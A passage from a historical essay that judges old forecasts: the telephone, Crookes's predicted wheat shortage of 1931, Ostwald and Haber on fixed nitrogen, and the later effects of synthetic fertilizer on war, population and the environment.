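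Orton had reasons to refuse. The telephone carried a faint voice over short distances and left no written record. His customers paid for written messages between distant cities, and Western Union's traffic had more than quadrupled in ten years. In addition, the offer came from Bell's backer, Gardiner Hubbard, who had spent years asking Congress to charter a company to compete with Western Union, a plan Orton had attacked in his 1873 letter.

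Other people who knew telegraphy well made the same mistake. Elisha Gray, who was working on his own telephone, told his lawyer in 1875 that Bell's "talking telegraph" had "no commercial value at present". British Post Office officials turned down Bell's English patent. In 1878 an assistant postmaster general tried to talk a colleague, Theodore Vail, out of leaving a good government job to manage the new telephone company.

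Bell predicted the telephone's future well. In March 1878 he told investors that wires would run from homes and shops to a central office, and that people in different cities would one day be able to talk to each other. He was promoting his company and gave no date. Many of his contemporaries expected the telephone to bring concerts and news into homes. A Budapest service that did this gained more than 6,000 subscribers after 1893, but radio later took over that use.

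About a year after Orton refused the patents, Western Union decided to enter the telephone business. It acquired rights to Gray's inventions, paid Thomas Edison to design a better transmitter and started its own service. Bell's company sued for patent infringement. In the settlement of November 1879, Western Union gave up about 56,000 telephones in return for a fifth of Bell's rental income for seventeen years. Western Union's telegraph business kept growing for decades, so Orton had not misjudged the telegraph. But in 1909 AT&T, the telephone company Vail by then headed, bought control of Western Union.

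## Crookes and the wheat shortage predicted for 1931

The argument over wheat, like the one over British coal, began with a speech to the British Association. Its president, the chemist William Crookes, told the meeting at Bristol on 7 September 1898 that England and all civilized nations stood "in deadly peril of not having enough to eat". He calculated that by about 1931 farmers would be using all the land that suited wheat, and the harvest would no longer feed everyone who depended on it. But he thought chemists could put off the danger for generations by making fertilizer from the nitrogen in the air.

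### Bread-eaters and acres

In *Address of the President before the British Association*, Crookes counted the world's "bread-eaters", meaning the people of Europe and the white populations of other continents. Their number had grown from 371 million in 1871 to 516.5 million in 1898, and he expected 746.5 million by 1931. Each needed about 4.5 bushels (270 pounds) of wheat a year, including seed for the next crop. The countries that supplied them had 163 million acres under wheat, with an average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre.

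He then considered how much land each of these countries could add. The United States, the largest exporter, had no suitable prairie left and would itself be importing wheat within a generation. Canada would reach its maximum of 12 million acres in twenty-five years. Argentina could never have more than 30 million. Nearly all of Siberia was too cold, and most of central Africa was too hot. He estimated that all countries together could add about 100 million acres.

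Crookes (1917), in *The Wheat Problem*, the third edition of a book based on the address, gives the full sum for 1931.

| | 1898 | 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| Bread-eaters | 516.5 million | 746.5 million |
| Wheat needed | 2,324 million bushels | 3,357 million bushels |
| Wheat land | 163 million acres | 263 million acres |
| Average crop at 12.7 bushels an acre | 2,070 million bushels | 3,340 million bushels |
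| Shortfall | 254 million bushels | 17 million bushels |

In Crookes's figures, the wheat shortfall looks worse for 1898 than for 1931. He explained that a run of unusually good harvests had hidden the 1898 shortfall, and farmers could still make it up by plowing more land. In 1931 the shortfall would be only half of one percent, but no new land would be left to plow, and ten years later the bread-eaters would need another 330 million bushels.

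Crookes's date of 1931 depended heavily on his estimates of land and yield. One more bushel an acre would have delayed the predicted shortage by about eight years, and another 10 million acres would have delayed it by about four.

Crookes also predicted a shortage in the coming year. The 1897 harvest had been poor, the world had used up its reserves, and he thought even a crop as large as that of 1894, the biggest on record, would not cover a year's needs. But farmers were already gathering a much bigger one. The National Bureau of Economic Research series *Wheat Crop for WORLD* puts the crop at 2,831 million bushels in 1894, 2,389 million in 1897 and 3,177 million in 1898.

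### Nitrate from Niagara

Crookes proposed growing more wheat on the land already in use. At 20 bushels an acre, the 163 million acres planted with wheat in 1898 would yield 3,260 million bushels, which he thought would meet demand thirty years later.

Crookes used results from Rothamsted, the experimental farm of John Bennett Lawes and Joseph Henry Gilbert, to work out how much fertilizer higher wheat yields would take. One field had grown wheat for thirteen years without manure and averaged 11.9 bushels an acre. For the next thirteen years it received 560 pounds of sodium nitrate an acre, along with other minerals, and averaged 36.4 bushels. Dividing 560 by the gain of 24.5 bushels gives about 23 pounds of nitrate for each extra bushel. Raising the world's average by 7.3 bushels would therefore take about 12 million tons of nitrate a year, ten times what Chile was exporting.

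This calculation attributed the whole gain to nitrate, although the other minerals probably helped. The Rothamsted field also casts some doubt on Crookes's claim that the world's wheat land was wearing out, because the field had yielded nearly as much as the world average per acre without any manure.

Cautious people in Chile expected the richer nitrate ore to last twenty to thirty years at the existing rate of export. Crookes included some poorer ore and put the total at about 50 million tons, which wheat farmers would use up in four years if they began using 12 million tons a year. He doubted that the poorer ore would ever be worth working, but the Guggenheim brothers' company opened a large plant to process it in 1926. By 1930 Chile had exported more than 50 million tons since his speech and still had plenty left.

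Crookes proposed replacing Chilean nitrate with nitrate made by burning the nitrogen in air. In 1892 he had shown that a strong electric discharge makes nitrogen combine with oxygen, and Lord Rayleigh had since done the same on a larger scale to isolate argon. Crookes calculated from Rayleigh's results that making a ton of nitrate would take 14,000 kilowatt-hours. He put the cost at £26 a ton with electricity from steam engines, but at no more than £5 with water power from Niagara. Chilean nitrate cost £7 10s. a ton. At the electricity prices he quotes, the power alone would cost about £19 with steam and £3 10s. with water, so his estimates may include other expenses.

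Crookes added that Niagara could supply the power for all 12 million tons "without much lessening its mighty flow". This was impossible on his own figures. Production would have needed about 19 million kilowatts of continuous power, and the entire river, falling all the way from Lake Erie to Lake Ontario, could provide only 5 or 6 million.

### The critics

Three days after the speech, The Spectator compared it to Jevons's coal scare and said things would probably prove "not so black as they are painted". The magazine was right about wheat, but it wrongly said Jevons had predicted a worldwide coal famine. In *The Wheat Problem*, an 1899 review of Crookes's book, the statistician Robert Giffen called the general idea "by no means novel" and listed earlier writers who had calculated when a supply would run short, including Malthus on food, Jevons on coal and the geologist Eduard Suess on gold.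 Suess had published his warning in 1877, nine years before the great gold discoveries in South Africa.

Few people knew more than Lawes and Gilbert about how long land could go on growing wheat. They were not worried either, according to *Science and Food Supply* (1930), an article in *Nature*, although Crookes had used their own field to make his case.

Crookes relied heavily on C. Wood Davis, a Kansas wheat grower and statistician who had been predicting scarcity for years. In 1897, *The World's Bread Supply Shrinking* in the Review of Reviews summarized one of his articles under the question "Is Universal Famine Near?" Davis calculated how many acres of each crop a population had used in the past, then applied the same ratio to a larger population.

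In October 1899 an article on Canada's wheat lands in Popular Science Monthly tested this method against Davis's earlier predictions. In 1890 he had predicted that after 1895 the United States would have to import breadstuffs, stop exporting cotton or accept a lower standard of living. But in 1898 the country exported more cotton than ever and imported less than $1 million worth of breadstuffs, about two-thirds of which was macaroni and similar products. Davis had also calculated that Americans would need 44.8 million acres of hay in 1895 and 49.2 million in 1900, but 42.8 million were enough in 1898.

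The article argued that such ratios change because farmers respond to prices. When wheat was cheap, American wheat land shrank from 39.9 million acres in 1891 to 34 million in 1895. When the price recovered, it grew to 44 million within three years. The amount of land planted with wheat at any one time was therefore a poor guide to how much land could grow it.

The writer was angriest about Crookes's figures for Canada. Crookes had given the area of Manitoba as 13 million acres, but the province had 41 million acres of land. The writer estimated that Canada had more than 75 million acres especially suited to wheat, compared with Crookes's limit of 12 million. By Crookes's method, the difference would have postponed the shortage by about twenty years. In 1923, when Crookes expected Canada to reach its maximum, it had about 22 million acres under wheat, and by 1930 about 25 million.

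Edward Atkinson, a Boston businessman who wrote on economics, made an even bolder claim for the United States in Popular Science Monthly in December 1898 and in a pamphlet. According to Crookes, Atkinson said that the country had 64 million acres of unused land that could yield 15 bushels an acre, and that farmers would plant it if Britain guaranteed a dollar a bushel in London. Crookes replied that the American share of the world's harvest had stayed at about a fifth for three decades. This did not answer Atkinson's claim about what a guaranteed price would do.

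Something like Atkinson's experiment took place during and after the First World War, when wheat passed two dollars a bushel. American farmers harvested about 74 million acres in 1919, some 30 million more than in 1898. Atkinson was right that a good price would bring in a lot of land, but he overestimated how much. Some of the new wheat land was on the dry western plains, and Crookes had described earlier settlers there giving up after repeated crop failures. Thirty-seven counties in western Kansas lost 45 percent of their people between 1888 and 1898. Farmers plowed up much of that region in the 1920s, and in the 1930s it had some of the worst dust storms in American history.

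Crookes answered his critics in the preface to his 1899 book, saying that his remarks had been "a warning rather than … a prophecy" and that the shortage would come only if wasteful farming continued. But in Bristol he had spoken of "my forecasts" and invited anyone who attended the Association's meeting thirty years later to judge them. In the same preface, he also told his critics to stone him as a false prophet if he was wrong. His calculation is specific enough to judge as a forecast, but it assumes that yields stay at 12.7 bushels.

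### Wheat in 1930

The Association met in Bristol again in September 1930, when farmers had far more wheat than they could sell. The table compares Crookes's figures with approximate figures for that time. Both sets exclude India, North Africa and western Asia.

| | Crookes's figure for 1931 | Around 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Bread-eaters | 746.5 million | Roughly 700 million |
| Wheat land | At most 263 million acres | Roughly 285 million acres |
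| Yield per acre | 12.7 bushels without more fertilizer | About 14.5 bushels |
| Crop | 3,340 million bushels | Roughly 4,100 million bushels |
| American exports | Little or nothing | Over 100 million bushels a year |
| World stocks | None to spare | About 1,000 million bushels |
| Price | Permanently higher | Under 50 cents a bushel in Chicago in October 1931, less than half the 1929 price |

The Depression explains part of the fall in price, since it made nearly everything cheaper, but wheat stocks had already begun to grow after the huge harvest of 1928. The United States government set up a Federal Farm Board, which bought wheat to support the price and held about 250 million bushels by mid-1931.

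People also ate less bread than Crookes had assumed. He called Europeans and their descendants "born wheat-eaters" and thought no other grain could replace wheat for them. But Americans switched to other foods, and the average person's flour consumption there fell from over 200 pounds a year before the First World War to about 170 pounds in 1930.

Joseph S. Davis, the Farm Board's chief economist until 1931, published an article on Crookes in 1932 called "The Specter of Dearth of Food". According to *In Memoriam Joseph Stancliffe Davis*, he examined every part of Crookes's argument, and the quality of the information behind it, to find out why the forecast was so wrong. He concluded that "political and social factors, not natural or economic limitations" were the main obstacles to rising living standards.

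Events soon supported Davis. In 1932 and 1933 millions of people starved in the Soviet Union after the government seized the peasants' grain and exported some of it. Crookes had said in 1898 that Russian peasants were starving while wheat growers sold grain abroad, but he treated this mainly as a reason to expect smaller exports.

Crookes's forecast about war was much better. He warned in 1898 that an enemy would treat wheat as contraband, and that Britain, which imported three-quarters of its wheat, had at best fourteen weeks' supply. In 1905 most members of a royal commission still expected supplies to fall only slightly in wartime. In 1917 German submarines sank so many merchant ships that the government feared the country would run out of food. Wheat was available overseas, but there were not enough ships to carry it.

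### Land, seed, machines and nitrogen

Between 1898 and 1930 the wheat crop in the countries Crookes counted roughly doubled. The land under wheat grew by about 75 percent and the yield by about 14 percent, so most of the extra wheat came from new land. Wheat acreage rose from 3.5 million to 25 million in Canada, from 6 million to about 20 million in Argentina, and from about 5 million to 18 million in Australia. Argentina stayed within the limit Crookes had set for it. The Soviet Union had about 80 million acres, more than twice the figure he gave for Russia and Poland, though the boundaries differ.

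New varieties made some of this land usable. Charles Saunders, the Canadian government's breeder, developed Marquis wheat in the 1900s. It ripened about a week earlier than the older kind, so it escaped the autumn frost farther north. Where other settlers had failed on the American plains, Russian immigrants succeeded with hardy wheats from home. In Australia, William Farrer bred wheats for dry country.

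Machinery also solved the shortage of workers that Crookes had expected to slow expansion. He thought that Canada and Argentina could add land only as fast as they found people to sow and harvest it. American farmers needed about 106 hours of work to grow 100 bushels of wheat just before the First World War, but only about 74 in the late 1920s. Tractors and trucks also replaced more than 7 million American horses and mules between 1918 and 1930, freeing land that had grown their feed. A century before, early supporters of the railways had expected steam to replace horses and free land in this way.

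Past wheat yields give some idea of how much synthetic nitrogen contributed. Bennett (1937), in *Trends of Yield in Major Wheat Regions since 1885*, compared fourteen regions, leaving out the Soviet Union and China. Between 1890 and 1910, before anyone sold synthetic ammonia, yields rose in all but three. Between 1910 and 1930, they fell in five.

However, an average yield can hide progress on individual farms. Bennett gives the example of a region where half the wheat area yields 20 bushels an acre and half yields 10, for an average of 15. If the poorer land's share of the area rises to four-fifths, the average falls to 12, although no field has become less productive. This partly explains why yields tended to fall where wheat was spreading fast, as on the Canadian prairies, and to rise in northern Europe, where the wheat area was steady or shrinking. It probably also explains some of the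 "very poor increase" in the world's yield that troubled Crookes in 1917.

Nitrogen did help in Germany. In 1917 Crookes reported that German farmers used more than three times as much nitrogen fertilizer per acre as British ones, but before the war most of it came from Chile or from coke ovens. In Australia the soil mainly lacked phosphate, although Crookes had told his audience that soil already contained everything wheat needed except nitrogen. Bennett's figures show Australian yields falling until 1898 and then rising quickly until 1907, as farmers adopted superphosphate.

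In *Future Food Supply*, the chemist Henry Armstrong looked back in 1930 on Crookes's speech, which he had heard in 1898. He wrote that synthetic ammonia had so far had "little, if any, effect upon wheat production" and had mainly upset the nitrogen market. A rough calculation supports him. Synthetic ammonia plants were then fixing about a million tons of nitrogen a year, and farmers used most of it on crops other than wheat, such as sugar beet, potatoes and rice. If a tenth of it went on wheat, it would have added about 60 million bushels at the Rothamsted rate, or between 1 and 2 percent of the crop.

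Armstrong then made a similar forecast himself. He said that phosphate and potash would limit the food supply, and that nations would soon be fighting over them. Supplies of both have kept up with demand so far.

### The arc and its rival

Crookes was right that chemists would soon fix nitrogen on an industrial scale, but he backed the process that lost. An electric arc heats air to about 3,000°C, and a little of the nitrogen and oxygen combine:

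N₂ + O₂ → 2NO

Only about 2 percent of the gas becomes nitric oxide, which breaks up again unless it cools very quickly. The nitric oxide then reacts with more oxygen and with water to form nitric acid, and adding limestone turns the acid into calcium nitrate, a fertilizer.

An American company tried an arc process at Niagara Falls in 1902 and gave up two years later. Kristian Birkeland and Sam Eyde ran theirs profitably in Norway, where water power was exceptionally cheap. Crookes had expected industry to use considerably less electricity than the laboratory. Rayleigh's apparatus had used about 85,000 kilowatt-hours for each ton of nitrogen, and the Norwegian furnaces still used 60,000 or more.

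The Haber–Bosch process used only a few thousand kilowatt-hours of electricity, mainly to compress the gases. It got most of its energy from coal, which was also used to make the hydrogen. A factory could therefore operate anywhere with cheap coal, including Britain. Lord Rhondda, the minister in charge of Britain's food supply, wrote in his introduction to the 1917 edition of Crookes's book that synthetic ammonia "depends in no degree upon a cheap supply of electricity". In the late 1920s the Norwegian company began switching to ammonia too.

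Crookes's choice of the arc was reasonable in 1898, and even Haber still preferred it in 1905. But Crookes started from his own experiment and asked only whether cheap electricity could make it profitable. He did not consider combining nitrogen with hydrogen.

### Did the warning change the outcome?

A warning can look like a failed forecast when people act on it and avert the danger. To defend Crookes this way, one would have to show that his address led people to fix nitrogen, and that the shortage would have come if they hadn't.

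Some evidence supports the first part. *Bread Supplied from the Atmosphere*, an early popular account, says that Crookes's "timely warning" spurred scientists all over the world. Rhondda thought the address had "roused all thoughtful minds" but complained that nineteen years later Britain had done comparatively little. The people who succeeded also had other reasons to try. Eyde had acquired rights to Norwegian waterfalls and wanted a use for their power. Haber began studying ammonia after a chemical firm in Vienna asked him about it, and BASF had a large market at home, since Germany bought about a third of Chile's nitrate. Two other German chemists, Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro, had patented a way of fixing nitrogen with calcium carbide before Crookes spoke. The address probably drew attention and perhaps money to the problem, but it is hard to name a process that would not have existed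 without it.

The second part of the defense fails because there would have been enough wheat in 1931 even if nobody had fixed nitrogen from the air. If yields had stayed at 12.7 bushels an acre, as Crookes's condition required, the 285 million acres of 1930 would have produced about 3,600 million bushels. That is more than the 3,357 million he said the world would need, and he had overestimated the number of bread-eaters.

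The address might even have made a shortage more likely by discouraging people from settling in Canada and growing wheat there. The writer in Popular Science Monthly complained that Crookes's statements about Canada, if believed, would seriously damage its prospects of settlement. But the population of the three prairie provinces tripled between 1901 and 1911.

Synthetic nitrogen became important for wheat much later than Crookes expected. The world's average yield did not pass his target of 20 bushels an acre until the late 1960s.

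## Synthetic nitrogen in war, population and the environment

By 1930 synthetic nitrogen had contributed little to wheat production, but it had supplied the German army with explosives through most of the First World War. Today it helps feed nearly half of humanity. The nitrogen that crops don't take up pollutes rivers, coastal seas and the atmosphere.

### Ostwald's warning about Chile

In 1900 gunpowder, smokeless powder and TNT all required nitrogen compounds, which manufacturers got mostly from Chilean nitrate. In a 1903 article, the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald argued that if two great powers went to war and one could close the few ports that shipped the nitrate, the other would have to stop fighting once its ammunition ran out. Britain had the largest navy, so Germany was more likely to lose its supply.

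Ostwald was also working on a remedy. In 1900 he thought he had made ammonia by passing nitrogen and hydrogen over hot iron, and he offered the process to BASF. Carl Bosch, then a young chemist there, showed that the ammonia came from nitrogen already in the iron. Ostwald gave up that process and, with his assistant Eberhard Brauer, developed a way of turning ammonia into nitric acid. They passed ammonia and air quickly over hot platinum:

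4NH₃ + 5O₂ → 4NO + 6H₂O

The nitric oxide then became nitric acid, as in the arc process. Germany's coke ovens produced plenty of ammonia, and before the war a factory near Bochum was turning some of it into nitric acid by this method. Like Otto Witt, Ostwald therefore had a commercial interest in worrying people about Chile.

Lord Rhondda, in his 1917 introduction to Crookes's book, credited Ostwald with foreseeing "the very plight in which his country" now was.

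### What Germany had ready in 1914

Before the war Germany used a little over 200,000 tons of fixed nitrogen a year, mostly as fertilizer, and about half of it came from Chile. The works at Oppau made twenty tons of ammonia a day, which supplied about 6,000 tons of nitrogen a year, or 3 percent of what the country used.

The army had planned for a short war and had made no arrangements to replace Chilean nitrate. In early August 1914 the industrialist Walther Rathenau found that the War Ministry had no general plan for raw materials and persuaded it to set up a department for them. The army then fired shells much faster than its staff had expected. By autumn the chemist Emil Fischer and others were warning officials that nitrate might run out within months.

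Germany's navy was the first to interrupt the nitrate trade. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Admiral Maximilian von Spee's squadron stopped shipments off Chile until a British fleet sank most of the squadron near the Falkland Islands on 8 December 1914. Britain then controlled the trade and closed the German market, which had been Chile's largest. Some nitrate probably reached Germany in the first months. *The Pressure of the Naval Blockade* (1915), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, says that supplies did not stop altogether at first, although British warships seized several cargoes bound for Germany.

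In the autumn of 1914 Bosch promised the War Ministry that BASF would turn Oppau's ammonia into nitrate. Platinum was scarce, so the company used a catalyst of iron and bismuth oxides instead. Until production began in May 1915, the army drew on existing stocks, nitrate captured in Antwerp and ammonia from coke ovens. French aircraft bombed BASF's main works that month, and the government later financed a second ammonia works at Leuna, in central Germany, which was harder to reach from the air. Leuna opened in April 1917.

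According to the encyclopedia entry *Haber, Fritz*, BASF's ammonia plants produced about 90,000 tons of fixed nitrogen in 1918. This was fifteen times Oppau's initial rate and equal to most of what Chile had once supplied, but the company had planned for a capacity of nearly 300,000 tons. Germany also produced more calcium cyanamide, the compound Frank and Caro made from calcium carbide, and bought nitrogen products from neutral Switzerland.

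The army had first claim on all this nitrogen. German farmers got roughly half as much as before the war, and the shortage contributed to poor harvests and hunger.

Ostwald's forecast was conditional, and its condition held from the end of 1914, when a hostile power controlled Chile's exports. Germany was in serious danger of running out of explosives, but it fought on for nearly four more years. If Ostwald's article is read as a prediction that a blockade must succeed, it overstated the effect, though he knew of a possible way out and had helped to create it. He has a better claim than Crookes to have given a useful warning, because the danger was real and other people used the kind of process he had recommended. The War Ministry acted eleven years after the article, in response to the shortage itself.

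*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) suggests that the ammonia prevented what might have been a swift Allied victory. This is plausible for 1915 or 1916, although Germany could still have made some explosives using nitrogen from coke ovens and cyanamide. The paper also links nitrogen from the Haber–Bosch process to 100 to 150 million deaths in the armed conflicts of the twentieth century. That figure covers nearly everyone who died in those wars, including people who starved and people shot with bullets whose propellant could have been made from Chilean nitrate, so it gives little indication of how many would have lived if Haber had failed.

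### Britain's delay

In 1917 Rhondda also called Britain and the United States "laggards for whom it is difficult to find excuse". Germany and Norway were fixing nitrogen from the air on a large scale, while Britain had made only "some very small beginning". He thought Britain should have acted ten years earlier and had lacked only "the foresight and the will".

The chemist Stanley Levy told a story in 1924 about how little British ministers understood the problem. During the submarine campaign, a member of the War Cabinet supposedly asked his neighbor at dinner what this nitrate was that everyone was making such a fuss about. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *The Seventh Wheeler Lecture* (2015) reprints the story but says it may be apocryphal.

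Rhondda was too hard on the British of 1907. Haber had not yet made ammonia in quantity, so they could have chosen only the arc process, which needed cheap water power, or the cyanamide process. They also had good reason to rely on their navy to keep the route to Chile open. As Rhondda himself pointed out, Chile still had plenty of nitrate in 1917, but there were too few ships to carry it. His criticism applies better to the years after 1913, when Oppau was working and everyone in the industry knew it.

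Britain was still slow to act after his warning. The government chose Billingham, in northeast England, as the site for a nitrogen works but did not finish the works before the armistice. The chemical company Brunner Mond bought the site and made its first ammonia there in 1924. In the United States, Congress had voted in 1916 to spend $20 million on nitrate plants. One of those built at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, used a version of Haber's process and never worked properly. Another there, which made cyanamide, started up only as the war was ending.

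### What Haber expected

In his Nobel lecture, given in Stockholm in June 1920 and reprinted in his *Fünf Vorträge aus den Jahren 1920–1923* (1924), Haber hardly mentioned the war and did not mention explosives. He said that comparing the growing demand for nitrate with Chile's estimated reserves had shown that a large-scale emergency was inevitable by about the middle of the century unless chemists found a way out. The world had used a few hundred thousand tons of fixed nitrogen a year around 1900, and one could foresee that it would need millions.

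Haber was wrong about the emergency, since Chile still exports nitrate. His forecast of demand was accurate for a while, as world production of fixed nitrogen reached about two million tons a year by 1930. Farmers now use more than 110 million tons a year as fertilizer. Erisman and colleagues say that Haber's vision was right and cite a figure of about 100 million tons, but this is generous, because he spoke only of "millions" and gave no date or upper limit. He deserves full credit only for predicting that demand would grow.

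Haber said that his process, together with the other ways of fixing nitrogen, seemed enough to end the worry about Chilean nitrate. But he added that it might not be the final answer, because soil bacteria fixed nitrogen by subtler means that chemists could not yet imitate, and still can't on an industrial scale.

He also said that practical use had not been the goal of his experiments, but that he would hardly have studied the reaction so closely if he had not been convinced that the economy needed it. Erisman and colleagues describe food as his main motive, which makes him sound more like Crookes than his own account in Stockholm did.

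Others who praised the process before 1930 described its benefits in similarly general terms. In *Award ceremony speech*, Ekstrand (1920) explained for the Swedish Academy that farmers would have to add fertilizer to get much larger crops from the same soil. Rhondda wrote that Britain could have synthetic ammonia "in any quantity for the making", but he wanted it to replace imported food, not to feed a larger population.

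Population experts of the 1920s did not foresee the effect either. In 1924 the American biologist Raymond Pearl fitted a curve to past growth and concluded that world population would level off at about two billion, a figure it passed within a few years. The plant geneticist Edward East estimated in *Mankind at the Crossroads* (1923) that the world could support at most 5.2 billion people, because each would need about 2.5 acres of land. Erisman and colleagues estimate that in 2008, 2.5 acres of arable land supported 4.3 people.

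### How many people synthetic nitrogen feeds

World population grew from about 1.6 billion in 1900 to more than 8 billion today. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed* finds that published estimates of the share of people who depend on synthetic nitrogen tend to agree. The two best-known estimates use different methods.

Smil (1999) concluded that almost two-fifths of humanity would not be here without synthetic ammonia. People need nitrogen in the form of amino acids, and crops, together with animals fed on crops, supply almost nine-tenths of the amino acids in food. Bacteria, rain, manure and crop residues provide about half the nitrogen those crops need, and synthetic fertilizer has to provide the rest. These figures imply that about 45 percent of the amino acids in food depend on synthetic fertilizer. Smil's estimate may be lower because he allowed for waste,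 since he says that rich countries could use much less fertilizer if they stopped producing too much food and ate fewer animals.

Erisman and colleagues compared actual harvests with the harvests they estimated for farming without the additional nitrogen. They assumed that other improvements, such as better seed and machinery, would have raised productivity by 20 percent between 1950 and 2000. On that basis, nitrogen fertilizer fed 44 percent of the world's people in 2000 and 48 percent in 2008.

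Their figures for the number of people supported by a hectare of arable land, 1.9 in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008, roughly reproduce this result. If productivity had risen by only 20 percent, a hectare would have supported 2.28 people in 2008, or 53 percent of the actual number. Nitrogen would then account for the other 47 percent, though this share depends heavily on the assumed 20 percent rise.

| Assumed gain in productivity without synthetic nitrogen | People per hectare | Share of people fed by synthetic nitrogen |
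|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 56% |
| 20% | 2.28 | 47% |
| 50% | 2.85 | 34% |
| 100% | 3.8 | 12% |

A doubling seems unlikely, because better varieties need more nitrogen to produce more grain. But no experiment could show whether 20 or 40 percent is more accurate.

For support, Erisman and colleagues cite an analysis by W. M. Stewart and colleagues, which attributed at least 30 to 50 percent of the whole crop yield to commercial fertilizers of all kinds. Erisman and colleagues misreport this as 30 to 50 percent of the increase in yields, due to nitrogen fertilizer. By the calculation above, the misreported figure would mean that nitrogen feeds only 17 to 28 percent of people, whereas the original fits the higher estimate much better.

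Both estimates remove the fertilizer but leave diets and farmland unchanged. Without a cheap way to fix nitrogen, people would have planted more beans and clover, plowed more grassland, returned more sewage to the fields and eaten less meat. They would also have had nitrogen from coke ovens, Chilean nitrate and perhaps the electric arc process. Smil considers some of these changes and argues, convincingly for today's population, that even the most careful recycling and the widest planting of legumes could not supply enough nitrogen for crowded countries with little farmland, such as Egypt and much of China. The estimates are therefore good evidence of how many people now depend on synthetic nitrogen, but weaker evidence of how many would never have been born without Haber.

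The growth in population also depended on better medicine and sanitation, which reduced deaths, while fertilizer made it possible to feed the people who survived. Plant breeders also had to develop shorter wheat and rice, because traditional varieties grow tall and fall over when farmers give them a lot of nitrogen. The short-stalked varieties that could use heavy doses spread only in the 1960s. A forecaster in 1913 would have had to foresee all of this to predict the population correctly.

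### Nitrogen that crops do not take up

According to Erisman and colleagues, farming used about 100 million tons of Haber–Bosch nitrogen in 2005, and people ate 17 million tons of nitrogen in crops, meat and dairy products. The share of nitrogen that cereal crops recovered fell from about 80 percent in 1960 to about 30 percent in 2000. Some of the unrecovered nitrogen returns to the air as harmless nitrogen gas. The rest can do damage more than once, since a single atom may help to form polluting particles in the air, wash into a river, feed algae in the sea and end up in a greenhouse gas.

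Erisman and colleagues write that Haber "could not foresee" these effects. Their claim is fairer for some effects than for others, because much of the science already existed when the Oppau plant opened.

| Effect | What scientists knew by 1913 | When people noticed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrate in drinking water | Rain washes nitrate out of fertilized fields | 1945, when a doctor in Iowa connected well water with sick babies |
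| Coastal water without oxygen | Nitrogen can limit plankton growth, and decay uses up oxygen | Early 1970s in the Gulf of Mexico |
| Nitrous oxide in the air | Soil bacteria can make it from nitrate, and it absorbs heat | 1939 for its presence in the air, the 1970s for the danger |

The nitrate problem was the easiest to predict. Lawes and Gilbert had drains under their wheat field at Rothamsted, and by the early 1880s they and their colleague Robert Warington had shown that the more ammonium fertilizer a plot received, the more nitrate ran out of its drain. They saw this as a waste of the farmer's money and recommended spreading fertilizer in spring, after the winter rain. Chemists also tested wells for nitrate, but treated it as a sign of sewage. Crookes took his figures for nitrate and wheat from Rothamsted, and asked only how much more grain the nitrate would produce.

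Hunter Comly, an Iowa doctor, reported in 1945 that well water high in nitrate could stop babies' blood from carrying enough oxygen. Most of the nitrate in those wells probably came from manure and sewage. In 1971 Barry Commoner and two colleagues used nitrogen isotopes to argue that fertilizer supplied more than half of the nitrate reaching a reservoir in Illinois. Other scientists disputed their method, but few doubted for long that fertilizer was a major source. In June 2025 the water utility for the Des Moines area of Iowa banned lawn watering because its treatment plants could barely remove nitrate from river water fast enough to meet demand.

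Predicting oxygen-starved seas would have required combining several findings. In 1899 the German biologist Karl Brandt argued that the supply of nitrogen limited how much plankton grew in the sea, and that rivers carried nitrogen there from the land. Sewage engineers knew that decaying matter could use up the oxygen in a river and kill the fish. Nobody seems to have combined these facts with the findings from the drains at Rothamsted and concluded that enough fertilizer on the land would feed algae at the coast, and that the dead algae would sink and use up the oxygen in deeper water.

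The closest forecast of nitrogen's effect on the ocean before 1930 was fictional. In *Daedalus* (1924), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a future student describing a nitrogen-fixing alga, invented in 1940, that doubled the wheat yield. Two years later it escaped into the sea, where it multiplied so fast that the surface of the tropical Atlantic set to jelly. Haldane saw that a lot of new nitrogen might transform the ocean, but he was writing about an organism, not a fertilizer. His story also ended with more fish, whereas real algal blooms often kill fish.

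Scientists found water with very little oxygen off Louisiana in the early 1970s and have mapped it almost every summer since 1985. The area covered about 4,400 square miles in 2025, which was below average. Researchers have identified more than 500 coastal sites worldwide with the same problem, though sewage and phosphorus cause part of it.

Haber could hardly have predicted the effects of nitrous oxide. In 1861 John Tyndall had measured how strongly it absorbs heat, and French chemists found in the 1880s that bacteria could make it from nitrate. But nobody knew the atmosphere contained any until the astronomer Arthur Adel detected it in 1939. The ozone layer, which nitrous oxide also damages, was discovered in 1913, the year Oppau opened. In 1970 the chemist Paul Crutzen showed how nitrogen oxides formed from nitrous oxide could destroy ozone, and by 1976 scientists were warning that more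 fertilizer could thin the ozone layer and warm the planet.

The World Meteorological Organization reported an atmospheric nitrous oxide concentration of 338 parts per billion for 2024, about 25 percent above the pre-industrial level. Agriculture produces most human emissions of the gas, from manure as well as synthetic fertilizer. Nitrous oxide is now also the most damaging ozone-depleting gas that people emit, because governments have phased out most of the others.

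### Why people foresaw the war best

| Effect | Best early forecast | Direction | Size | Date | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | Ostwald, 1903 | Right about the danger | Overstated, since Germany found substitutes | None given | Right |
| Population | Haber, 1920 | Right about more food | Far too vague, with no estimate of people | None given | Right that nitrogen limited crops |
| Environment | None that named fertilizer | No forecast | No forecast | No forecast | Scientists knew parts of it |

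Ostwald's argument was short and rested on public facts: armies needed nitrate, nearly all of it came through a few ports in one country, and some navies were strong enough to close those ports. He did not have to guess how much nitrogen people would use in fifty years. His argument also concerned a deliberate act by an enemy, a kind of danger that governments employ people to study. The German army still did not prepare, because its planners believed the war would end before the nitrate ran out.

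Nobody had a good way to estimate how much synthetic nitrogen would affect population. Chemists could predict that more nitrogen would grow more food, but they did not know how cheap it would become or how many people the food would support. The crops that would make the best use of it did not yet exist.

Pollution also depended on quantity. The twenty tons of ammonia a day made at Oppau could not have harmed the sea, but the world now makes more than twenty thousand times as much. Anyone who, like Haber, expected only a few million tons of nitrogen a year had little reason to worry about the coasts. Knowledge about nitrogen was also divided among agricultural chemists, marine biologists and sewage engineers, none of whom were responsible for what happened after it left the farm.

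Haber described part of the problem in his Nobel lecture. He explained that industrial countries carried the nitrogen in their crops to distant cities, and that it never returned to the soil. He mentioned this to show why farmers needed more fertilizer, and did not discuss where the lost nitrogen went.

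## The cases compared

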